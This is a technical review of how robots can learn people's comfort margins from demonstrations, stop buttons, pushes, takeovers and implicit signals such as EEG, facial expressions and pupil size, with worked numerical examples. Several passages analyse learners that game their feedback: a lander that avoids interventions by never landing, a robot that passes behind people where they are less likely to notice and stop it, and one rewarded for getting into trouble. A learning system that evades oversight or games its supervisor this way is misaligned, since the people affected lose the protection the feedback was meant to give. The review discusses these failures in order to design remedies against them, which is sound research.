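Papadopoulos and Vouros propose SafeQIL, a method that learns from demonstrations without writing down a constraint. They argue that earlier methods judge whole runs too severely. Malik and colleagues, for example, calculate the probability that a run is permissible by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, so a run of 100 steps that each look 99% safe scores only 37%. SafeQIL works step by step, using a classifier to estimate how much each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The robot learns from the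 task reward as usual in familiar states but receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The method also discourages it from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than what the person did in the most similar demonstrated state. This gives the robot a reason to return to familiar states after a mistake.

The table compares it with an unconstrained learner and with VICRL, a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives reward first and cost second.

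| Task | Human | Unconstrained learner | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Press the right button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push an object to a goal | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

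SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% relative to the unconstrained learner. On three of the four tasks it still did worse than the people it learned from in both reward and cost, and on the button task the standard deviation of its cost across training runs exceeded the mean. VICRL did better on the circling task, where the limit is a simple boundary that the unconstrained learner constantly crosses, so the demonstrations show it clearly. On the first task, VICRL didn't reduce the cost at all.

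The human rewards show a difficulty that doesn't appear with simulated experts. On the first task, people earned 11.4, while a learner that ignored the hazards earned 27.5. Some of that gap comes from avoiding hazards and some may come from awkward keyboard steering, but the data can't separate the two. A method that attributes the whole gap to a constraint will infer one that is too strict. On the pushing task, people stayed safe and still earned five times as much as the unconstrained learner. The standard loop increases the penalty on places that only the learner visits because it assumes the learner went there to earn more reward, but here the learner may have gone there because it couldn't do the task.

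## What do stops, corrections and takeovers say about a person's comfort margin?

A person who shares a corridor with a working robot can react to it by pressing a stop button, pushing its arm aside or taking the controls. People intervene like this while something is bothering them, so an intervention can be more direct evidence of a comfort margin than a demonstration, in which the person does the task in the robot's place. But the timing of an intervention also depends on how fast the person reacts, whether they are watching and how much they trust the robot.

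### What shifts the margin

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall began studying the distances people keep from one another, a field he called proxemics. He divided the space around a person into zones, the innermost of which, the intimate zone, extends to 0.45 m. Robotics researchers have often used these zones unchanged. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) object that the zones describe encounters between people, and that the intimate zone has a different size when a robot approaches. They also cite experiments by Neggers and colleagues in which people wanted more room from faster robots.

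In one experiment, 32 volunteers each walked towards a wheeled robot five times in a corridor 3.2 m wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot drove at 1.4 m/s for half the volunteers and 2.8 m/s for the rest. An operator steered it by remote control, though the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. Comfort rose steeply as the closest distance increased past about 0.5 m, then levelled off.

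Comfort was most closely related to the shortest projected time to collision, which is how long the robot and person had before they would collide if neither changed course or speed. The strength of that relationship was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.22 for closest distance and 0.21 for speed. For lateral distance, the gap as the two passed each other, it was 0.17 and not statistically significant, although Neggers and colleagues had found that comfort increased steadily with that gap.

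Jafari and colleagues combined six such measures into a predictor of whether a person would rate their comfort at 4 or 5. The odds of comfort were 3.67 times higher when it predicted comfort than when it did not. The predictor was right in 66% of 145 trials, but people were comfortable in 66% of all trials, so predicting comfort every time would have worked about as well. They also acknowledge that they built and tested the predictor on the same data. The robot's motion affects comfort, but a formula based on motion alone predicts a particular person's comfort poorly.

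### Where 41 people stopped a humanoid

A robot's shape also affects the comfort margin, and a humanoid's shape changes whenever its arms move. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk straight towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s from 3.5 m away. Each participant pressed a mouse button when the robot reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. They did this once for each of four arm postures in each of two rooms, 2.5 m and 5 m wide, in random order.

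The table shows the distance between the centres of the robot and the chair once the robot had stopped. The last column gives the distance that covers 80% of the recorded stops, with both rooms combined.

| Arm reach in front of the torso | Mean, narrow room | Mean, wide room | 80% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (arms down) | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
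| 45 cm (fully extended) | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Fully extending the arms added 36 cm to the mean distance in the narrow room and 31 cm in the wide one. Since this put the hands 45 cm further forward, they were 9 to 14 cm closer to the average participant than the front of the torso had been with the arms down. The 80% boundary moved by 59 cm, more than the hands did. A robot that kept a fixed gap between its nearest part and the person would therefore stay further away than the average participant required, but still come too close for the more cautious ones. Gao and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether people were judging the distance to the torso, the hands or the whole robot.

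Room size did not detectably change where people stopped the robot, but in the narrow room they reported slightly less comfort, their pupils were larger, and 36 of the 41 said afterwards that they had felt more constrained by the robot there. People could also be uncomfortable even though they had chosen when to stop the robot. After each trial, they rated the approach from 1 to 7, and the average was about 3 when the arms were fully extended. A robot that always halts just short of where people would stop it may therefore still make them uncomfortable.

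The participants were mostly young people from a university community, with an average age of 25, and 27 of them had never interacted with a physical robot. Every participant was seated, and the robot always approached from the front. Gao and colleagues warn against treating the distances as fixed thresholds for everyone.

### From stopping distances to a planning limit

To use these results in a planner, Gao and colleagues estimate the probability $P_I(d, A)$ that a person would stop the robot by the time it is at distance $d$ with arm posture $A$. This is roughly the share of recorded stops at distances greater than $d$. The planner then has to satisfy

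$$\max_t\; P_I(d_t, A_t) \le 0.20 .$$

This constraint is soft because it has to hold with a set probability. Suppose the robot's goal is 1.10 m from the person. A rule that ignores posture and uses the 0.88 m boundary everywhere lets the robot reach the goal with its arms extended, where the estimated probability of a stop is 36%. If the robot follows the limit for extended arms, it halts at 1.47 m, 37 cm short of the goal. But it can lower its arms there and walk on to 1.10 m, where the estimated probability of a stop is then 7.8%. Of 17 goals between 0.80 and 1.60 m, the planner that could change posture reached ten and the one that kept the arms extended reached three.

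These figures were calculated, and nobody watched the robot change posture. The 20% limit also applies to each moment separately rather than to the whole approach. A fifth of people would already have stopped the robot by 1.47 m with its arms out, so the probability of a stop at some point in the approach is at least 20%. It could be as high as 28% if none of the people who object at 1.10 m had objected earlier.

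The 20% also describes differences between people, so it doesn't mean that the reader in the corridor will object on one day in five. That reader may object every day if cautious, or never if easygoing. The population boundary is a reasonable starting point for a robot that meets strangers, but a robot that passes the same reader every morning needs to learn that reader's own margin.

### What half a second costs

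Gao and colleagues recorded each distance after the robot had come to a complete stop. By then, the person had noticed that it was too close and pressed the button, the signal had reached the robot and the robot had braked. If $m$ is the margin the person wants, $v$ is the speed and $\tau$ is the delay, the recorded distance is roughly

$$d_{\text{stop}} = m - v\tau .$$

At 0.4 m/s, a half-second delay reduces the distance by 20 cm. With that delay, the boundary of 0.88 m would correspond to a desired margin of 1.08 m, and the boundary of 1.47 m to a desired margin of 1.67 m. At 1.4 m/s, the speed in the slower corridor trials, the same delay would reduce the distance by 70 cm.

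Nobody measured the delay in this experiment, so the size of the correction is unknown. Participants had a practice trial and may have learned to press early, which would reduce the bias or reverse it. If the delay was the same in every posture, it cancels out when we subtract one mean from another. The 31 to 36 cm that extended arms added is therefore more reliable than any of the absolute distances.

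### Learning from a push

A push gives more information than a stop because it has a direction. Robot arms that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring and return to its planned path when the person lets go. If that path was too close, the person has to push again. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong, and changes the objective during the task.

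Their method works in four steps:

1. The robot plans the path $\xi_R$ that scores best under its current weights $\theta$, where the score is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the person.
2. When the person pushes, the robot bends the rest of this path smoothly in the direction of the force. The result, $\xi_H$, is its estimate of the path the person wanted.
3. It adds up the features along each path to get $\Phi(\xi_R)$ and $\Phi(\xi_H)$, and moves the weights by the difference, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$:

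$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big].$$

4. It plans again with the new weights and continues the task.

In the easy corridor from the first section, passing at clearance $d$ adds $4d^2$ seconds of detour, and the robot applies a penalty of $w$ seconds per metre of shortfall from 1.2 m. The best clearance is then $w/8$. With $w = 4$, the robot plans to pass at 0.5 m. If the reader pushes it out to 0.9 m, the shortfall falls from 0.7 to 0.3 m. With the weight on delay fixed and a step size of 5, $w$ rises by $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, to 6, and the robot now plans to pass at 0.75 m. A second push to 0.9 m raises $w$ to 6.75 and the clearance to 0.84 m. The changes get smaller as the robot approaches the clearance the reader wants. With a step size of 20, the first push would have raised $w$ to 12 and the clearance to the full 1.2 m, and the reader would have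 had to push the robot back.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm started each of three tasks with a different wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table or move it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control alone, learning reduced the force people applied and the time they spent pushing, and brought the arm's behaviour closer to the target. Participants rated how well the robot understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 with learning and 1.7 without. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

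However, the researchers chose the target behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate a known preference by pushing, but it does not test whether the method would find the margin each person wants. The robot also started with the two relevant features already specified. With more features, a single push can change several at once. If someone pushes the arm away from their face and the cup happens to rise, the update changes the weights on both height and distance. Bajcsy and colleagues expect that a robot would have to gather more information to tell which change the person meant.

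### Combining pushes with other feedback

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score the robot's states, so they don't need a list of features. They turn each kind of feedback into comparisons between two paths and apply the noisy-choice model to each pair, under which the person is more likely to choose the path with the higher total score.

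Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable. A demonstration should score higher than randomly bent versions of itself. A corrected stretch of path should score higher than both the robot's original and bent versions of the correction. When a person ranks two paths the robot has shown them, the preferred one only has to score higher than the other. Each of these three kinds of feedback has its own loss, and the training objective is their sum.

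The method assumes that people who correct the robot push it to the best place. Someone who pushes it from 0.25 m to 0.6 m may have stopped because 0.6 m was tolerable. The method would still learn that 0.6 m is better than 0.7 m, and the learned margin would be too small.

Mehta and Losey tested the method with 15 people, divided into groups of five that each taught a robot arm one task. Every participant used four learning methods and gave each one six inputs, which for the new method were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. In the task most like keeping a comfort margin, the arm had to reach a goal while staying away from the participant, and the new method came closer to the ideal path than the other three. In simulations with 20 inputs, the new method did about as well as feature-based methods, or worse, when those methods included every relevant feature, but it did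 better when they lacked one or more.

The robot's competence also affected the feedback it got in the experiment. Two of the comparison methods let participants correct just part of the path, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they chose to demonstrate the whole path again. People are unlikely to fine-tune the distance to their elbow while the robot is still missing the table, so corrections to a comfort margin may appear only once the robot can do the rest of the task.

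### What a stop says about the steps before it

A stop doesn't show where the robot should have gone, and because people react late, the cause may lie several steps back. One way to fit a cost function to stops is to model the probability $p_t$ that the person presses the button at step $t$. This probability rises with the learned cost of the current state:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(s_t) - b)}}, \qquad P(\text{first stop at } T) = p_T \prod_{t<T} (1 - p_t).$$

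Here $b$ sets how much cost the person tolerates before a stop becomes likely. The probability of a run without a stop is the product of all the $(1-p_t)$ terms. Training fits the cost function to maximize the probability of all the recorded runs, including those without a stop.

Suppose a robot approaches a person from 1.5 m in steps of 10 cm, and the person stops it at 0.8 m. Assume for simplicity that the person has a 60% chance of pressing stop at each step inside their comfort margin and a 1% chance at each step outside it. If the robot's model initially gives equal probability to margins of 0.8 m, 0.9 m and 1.0 m, their probabilities after the stop are 64%, 26% and 10%. A model that assumed instant reactions would put nearly all the probability on 0.8 m and learn a margin that is too small.

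Runs without a stop are harder to interpret. If there is a 50% chance that the person isn't paying attention during a given pass, even a very close pass without a stop is evidence of at most 2 to 1 against a wide margin. Ten such passes could reach about 1,000 to 1 if the person's attention varied independently from pass to pass. But if the 50% is instead the chance that this person never uses the button, the evidence stays at no more than 2 to 1, however many passes go by without a stop.

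### A lander that never lands

Another approach trains the robot directly to avoid interventions, without a cost function. RLIF (Luo et al., 2024) gives a reward of −1 when a person steps in and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then lowers the estimated value of earlier actions that made the intervention likely.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that a policy can minimize interventions without learning the task. They represent each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The possible visit frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and the expected number of interventions is a linear function on it. The policies with the fewest expected interventions therefore make up one face. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, that face is a single point, and avoiding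 interventions is enough to learn the task. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action, the face is large and includes many policies that never do the task.

In one simulation, a spacecraft has to land, and the supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. A coffee robot trained the same way could avoid every complaint by never entering the corridor.

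Their alternative, RIFT, starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\omega$ sets the price of that difference. The robot avoids interventions while otherwise changing its behaviour as little as possible. For side-constraints, the designer usually knows the task reward and can add it to the objective, as Pronovost and colleagues note.

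In tests, RIFT also worked well with late and unreliable stops. With no delay, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of runs and RLIF in 62%. When stops came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that needed a stop, RIFT succeeded in 95% of runs and RLIF in 20%. Unnecessary stops did more harm because they ended the run early. When 99% of good runs got one, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

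The supervisor in all these tests was a program. The success rates count landings and don't measure how accurately the lander learned the supervisor's limit. Much of RIFT's advantage comes from the starting policy, which was trained on demonstrations by an optimal pilot. RIFT brought almost no improvement when the starting policy was trained only to avoid interventions. A delivery robot whose starting policy brushes past people would have to learn the comfort margin entirely from the stops.

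### People also step in when nothing is too close

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to take over from a robot when it had made little recent progress. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in, although simulated supervisors usually step in when that action is much worse than the best one. *Q-OIL* measures progress over the last $k$ steps as $g_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, where $V^*(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ under a well-trained policy. Its simulated supervisor steps in with probability $\alpha$ when $g_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and with a normally smaller probability $\beta$ when it is not. Six learning algorithms ranked by their success with this simulated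 supervisor came out in the same order as when they were ranked with real people.

Takeovers prompted by slow progress make it harder to infer a person's limit. If the robot waits 1.5 m from the reader, and the reader gets impatient and steers it past, a method that treats the state before each takeover as bad will learn that 1.5 m is too close. The people in this experiment were helping a robot learn to handle objects and had no comfort margin to protect, so slow progress may be a less common reason for takeovers elsewhere. But a learner still needs to allow for both impatience and discomfort, for example by giving less weight to takeovers that follow a long pause.

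What people do after taking over is imperfect too. Their corrections were worse than their own demonstrations, and the policies the robots eventually learned often chose better actions in the same situations. Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. It adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for steps that the person controlled, and trains two estimates of future reward:

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}} \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

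The robot chooses its actions using $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both estimates take the value of later steps from $Q_{\text{task}}$. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to earlier actions. At a discount factor of 0.99, an action ten steps before a takeover would receive about 90% of it, so the robot would have a reason to get into trouble and wait for help. Teegavarapu and colleagues report task success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. Task success doesn't show that the robots learned how close people wanted them to come.

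### Separating the limit from the habit

When a robot learns to avoid stops, its behavior reflects the person's stopping habits as well as their limits. In one of the landing simulations, Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor stop even descents that an expert pilot would make, and RIFT learned to come down more slowly than the expert. A robot can become overcautious in the same way if its supervisor is overcautious, or careless if its supervisor is inattentive.

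A robot that minimises stops may also learto pass people where they are less likely to notice it. The probability of a stop is roughly the probability that the person notices the robot multiplied by the probability that they object. Suppose the reader would object to 80% of passes at 0.3 m and 10% of passes at 1.0 m, and notices 90% of passes in front but only 10% of passes behind. Passing at 1.0 m in front then leads to a stop 9% of the time, and passing at 0.3 m behind leads to one 8% of the time. The robot will therefore choose the closer pass behind the reader, even though the reader is much more likely to object to that distance.

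The remedy is to estimate the two probabilities separately and plan using only the one for objections. This requires evidence of what the person noticed, such as camera footage showing which way they were facing. It also requires an assumption about how much people mind a robot behind them, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

When a person stops a robot depends on how quickly they trust it to halt, as well as on the margin they want. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, someone who wants a margin $m$ and expects it to take $\hat\tau$ seconds to halt will press the button at a distance of $m + v\hat\tau$. At 0.4 m/s, a person who wants 0.6 m and expects a one-second delay presses at 1.0 m, and so does a person who wants 0.8 m and expects half a second. If either of them begins to press later after a month with the robot, they may have become comfortable with a smaller gap, or they may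 have learned that the robot brakes promptly. Jafari and colleagues found no significant change in comfort over five trials, but that is too short a time to show what happens over weeks.

Slowing down helps tell these two people apart. At 0.2 m/s, the first would press at 0.8 m and the second at 0.9 m. This works only if the margin stays the same at different speeds, and the corridor experiments suggest that it changes.

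A robot can also avoid the timing problem by asking people to compare passes after they are over. Mehta and Losey train three copies of their network and look for pairs of paths that the copies confidently rank differently. The robot performs both paths and the person says which was better. The answer doesn't depend on how quickly the person can press a button, but the comparison takes some of their time, and they may have to experience a pass that comes too close.

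## Can gaze, expressions and brain signals stand in for deliberate feedback?

Stop buttons, pushes and comparisons work only if the person bothers to use them. People give a learning agent plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards, according to earlier research cited in *Facial feedback for reinforcement learning* (2020). A reader who stopped the robot on Monday and Tuesday may put up with it by Friday, and a robot that learns from stops would then infer that its clearance is acceptable.

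The reader may still frown, glance up or tense when the robot comes too close. Such signals take no effort, don't interrupt anyone and are available whenever the sensors are running. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make this case in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, but they expect the signals to carry less information per minute than deliberate feedback and to be harder to interpret.

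### A reward made from brain recordings

An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person perceives a mistake, including one made by a machine. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes on the scalp, usually as a negative dip followed by a positive peak. People produce it involuntarily, so a robot could in principle receive a judgement of each movement without anyone pressing a button.

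Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm. The arm has to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Kim and colleagues point out that people usually want an arm to leave some space around such objects, even if the path is longer. Their method has four steps:

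1. A neural network, trained on labelled recordings, takes two seconds of EEG and estimates the probability $p$ that it contains an error response.
2. The method turns this estimate into a reward of $1-p$.
3. It adds this reward, with a weight $w$, to a task reward $r$ that pays for placing the can and penalises collisions.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the arm's policy to increase the total, over 150 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

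The total at each step is

$$r + w(1-p) = (r + w) - w\,p .$$

Since $w$ is constant and every episode has the same length, adding the reward is equivalent to penalizing $p$ with weight $w$. The resulting constraint is soft because violating it incurs a penalty but is still allowed.

Kim and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One was the task reward alone, which they call sparse because it gives no feedback on most of the arm's movements. The other was a dense reward that also scored how closely the arm followed a good path. The table gives averages for the last third of training. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path, so higher is better. Path deviation is the arm's typical distance from the ideal path, so lower is better.

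| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense, designed by hand | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the brain signal and 0.45 for the dense reward. The network classified EEG correctly 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but only slightly better than chance for others.

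A classifier with that many errors can still train a policy because its errors partly average out. Suppose it gives a yes or no and is right with probability $a$, whether or not there was an error response. The average reward is $a$ for a good movement and $1-a$ for a bad one, a difference of $2a-1$. At 90% accuracy the difference is 0.8, and at 70% it is 0.4. The arm needs more experience to learn from the smaller difference, but good movements still get a higher average reward. This holds only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to what the arm does.

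### Nobody was watching the arm

The EEG recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a robot behave unexpectedly. Kim and colleagues replayed them during the simulation, so nobody was reacting to the distance between the simulated arm and the cereal box. The rule used to match the old recordings to the arm's new movements determined what the arm could learn about clearance.

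The results don't include clearance either. Kim and colleagues scored the arm on success, collisions and how closely it followed a predefined expert path. They interpret its lower path efficiency as the expected result of following human preferences instead of the shortest route. But wandering also lengthens a path, and the arm with the sparse reward, which almost never completed the task, had nearly the same efficiency. The expert path may have kept a sensible distance from the objects, but a single path cannot represent the different margins that 12 people might want.

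The study raised the success rate from zero to 39%, which supports the claim that a noisy signal of this kind can shape a policy. It didn't test whether the signal indicates a person's comfort margin. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same framework, task and recordings, so it adds no independent confirmation. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also trained its classifiers offline. It reports faster learning for an arm reaching among obstacles, with success rates sometimes higher than those achieved with a sparse reward.

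### A real arm and a wine glass

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing the margin. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), 13 people wore EEG caps while a real robot arm moved around obstacles on a table, in most trials a single wine glass. Participants held a joystick and released it when they expected a collision. The method learned only from the EEG, and the researchers used the joystick to label the training data and check the results.

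The method gave each path a weight of $1-p$, so paths that probably provoked an error response counted for less. It then fitted a reward function made of bell-shaped curves of different widths, all centred on the glass. This produced a ring of preferred distances around the glass, which the robot's next path followed.

In the first experiment, eight people corrected 60 of 224 paths before the robot adapted and 9 of 336 while it was adapting. In the second, where five people had the arm move objects between several places, corrections fell from 41 of 192 to 24 of 320. The earlier paths used random settings, so a fixed, generous distance from the glass might have reduced corrections too. But the robot learned to pass closer to the glass for some people than for others, and the settings it learned were more similar to those each person had accepted than to those they had corrected.

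This worked even though the classifier was right only about 70% of the time while the robot was moving. To evaluate the classifier, the researchers collected about 61 acceptable and 11 unacceptable paths per person in the first experiment. If the classifier was 70% accurate on both kinds, it would have detected about 8 of the 11 unacceptable paths and raised about 18 false alarms. Most of the stops would therefore be unnecessary if the robot stopped at every alarm. Weighting several whole paths together reduces the effect of each false alarm.

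In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023) extended the analysis of these data to 17 people to find out how much the signal differed from person to person. They trained a classifier on the EEG results to predict which paths a person would reject from the path's length and its closest distance to the glass. It was right 89.9% of the time when trained on that person's EEG and 88.1% when trained on someone else's. The brain signal therefore reflected individual margins, but using another person's data lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. People agreed about paths that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous and differed mainly about those in between.

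The margin in these experiments was around a glass, and participants were watching for collisions, but a person may dislike having a robot near their face even when they are sure it won't touch them. Each participant also had to watch about 400 paths, joystick in hand, to train the classifier before the robot could learn from three to five new ones. The robot could have learned directly from those 400 judgements if the person could easily use a joystick, but Batzianoulis and colleagues developed the method for people with severe motor disabilities, for whom deliberate corrections are much harder.

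### What a face shows

Cameras can record facial reactions without an EEG cap. Cui and colleagues' EMPATHIC framework first trains a network to predict reward from people's reactions to a task whose reward is known, then uses that network to teach a robot a task whose reward is unknown. The network doesn't take the robot's state or action as input, so it can be reused across tasks.

For training, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told them their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a robot would learn from those reactions.

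The six authors first tried to rank the three objects by reward themselves, watching the faces alongside a display that hid what the objects were. Their average Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing, was 0.21. This means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Only one author did significantly better than chance, with a $\tau$ of 0.57.

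The trained network also beat chance on recordings it had not seen. When ten new people watched the taxi live, it improved on a random policy for nine of them, and for seven it ended up assigning the most probability to rewards that lead to the best behaviour. The network ranked eight recordings of a real robot sorting rubbish with a $\tau$ of 0.70. That result came from averaging the reactions of all the viewers, whereas a robot in someone's home would usually have only one or two faces to learn from.

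These participants reacted to gains and losses in a task that affected their pay, so the network learned to recognise task reward. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether it would recognise discomfort at a robot that does its task well but comes too close. The participants also sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, unlike the reader in the corridor, who has a book.

### What the eyes show

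In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied people's comfort with their distance from a humanoid robot. Nineteen people wore eye-tracking glasses and talked to the robot, Ameca, which is 1.87 m tall, for three minutes at each of four distances: 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m. After each conversation, they rated their comfort on a scale up to 10.

Average comfort was 8.3 at 2.0 m and between 7.6 and 7.7 at the three closer distances. The overall effect of distance was statistically significant, but no two distances differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone went through the distances in the same order, ending with the closest. By then people might have been more used to the robot, or more tired.

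The researchers trained several models to predict from the eye data whether a person was comfortable, with a rating of 8 as the dividing line, and tested each model on people it hadn't been trained on. The best was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on measured values. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often its predictions of that class are correct, was 0.73. Its most useful feature was the smallest pupil diameter.

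The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 49 of the 76 test cases belonged to the class being scored. Putting every case in that class would have been 64% accurate, only slightly below the tree's 67%, with an F1 score of 0.78.

An earlier study of conversations between people, led by Watanabe, reached an F1 score of 0.87 with a Transformer, a more complex neural network. In conversations with the robot Ameca, a Transformer scored 0.57. The most informative feature also changed, from a measure of where people looked to pupil size. A designer therefore can't assume that signs of discomfort learned from conversations between people will work in conversations with robots.

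Pupils also widen with alertness and mental effort, including the effort of answering questions about films and travel. Gao and colleagues found that pupils were larger in the narrow room, even though people stopped the robot at about the same distance. A larger pupil therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person wants the robot to stay farther away.

### One reaction, many possible causes

A bodily reaction may show that something was wrong, but not which action or object caused the problem or how serious it was. This is a form of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier event caused a later result.

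Suppose the reader grimaces as the robot passes quickly at a distance of 0.4 m, carrying a full cup above the book. The robot initially assigns equal probability to four explanations: the reader minds the distance, the speed or the cup, or is reacting to the book. The chance of a grimace is 60% under each of the first three explanations and 10% under the last. After one grimace, distance, speed and cup each have a probability of 32%, and the book has 5%. Ten more identical passes with a grimace each time would rule out the book almost completely, but would leave the other three at 33% each.

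The robot has to change one thing at a time to separate the possible causes. If it next passes slowly at the same distance with the same cup and the reader grimaces again, the probability that speed was the cause falls to about 8%. But in ordinary use, distance, speed and load often change together. The wine glass data have the same problem, because the shortest paths usually also pass closest to the glass. Iwane and colleagues found that path length predicted the EEG results slightly better than distance from the glass did (76% compared with 73%), although the participants were trying to prevent a collision.

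Timing makes this harder because people may react late, or in advance if they can see what is coming. EMPATHIC therefore uses video from before and after each event, which delays its predictions. The right length of video depends on the task. People watching the sorting robot seemed to react to a whole movement, such as picking up a can and dropping it in the bin, so Cui and colleagues had to average the scores over each recording. The averages rank whole recordings but don't show which part of a movement was bad. In the wine glass experiments, the classifier detected an error response an average of 0.76 seconds after the participant released the joystick, and a robot moving at 0.4 m/s travels 30 cm in that time.

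The network's output $p$ estimates how likely an error response is, so it doesn't measure how much the person minds either. Kim and colleagues treat it as a graded evaluation, but they trained the network on recordings labelled only as error or no error. If $p$ is 0.9 when the reader is mildly annoyed and 0.6 when the reader is alarmed, the robot is penalized more for the annoyance. Such a signal is better suited to limiting how often the reader reacts than to penalizing the robot in proportion to the reader's discomfort.

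Error-related potentials can also mislead a robot because, according to Batzianoulis and colleagues, they occur when an action doesn't match what a person expected. If a robot suddenly makes a wide detour around the reader, it might provoke one even if the reader likes the extra space. If it passes at 0.3 m every morning, the reader might come to expect this and stop producing the signal, while still disliking it. The robot could then earn a high reward by being predictable without learning the margin. Participants in the wine glass experiments released the joystick about as often late in calibration as early on, but a single session can't show what happens after weeks of living with a robot. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model of facial reactions doesn't account for changing expectations either.

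### Learning from the person's share of the work

A robot working with a person can also learn from what the person does. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, call this implicit feedback, though the actions are deliberate parts of the task, not bodily reactions. In their experiment, a robot hands over pizza ingredients and a person assembles the pizza. The person may want the ingredients in a certain order, or no more than one or two on the table at a time. Both preferences limit how the pair make the pizza without changing which pizza they make.

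The method, called PIE, assumes that the same preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ apply to the person's actions and the robot's. It scores an action as

$$R(s,a) = R^{\text{goal}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features that might matter and $\gamma$ here sets how much preferences count relative to the goal. Under the noisy-choice model, each thing the person does is evidence that it scored well compared with the other things they could have done. Participants can also press a button to approve or reject what the robot just did. A rejection is evidence that some other action would have been better, but it doesn't show which one. The person's own actions provide more specific evidence because they show what the person chose.

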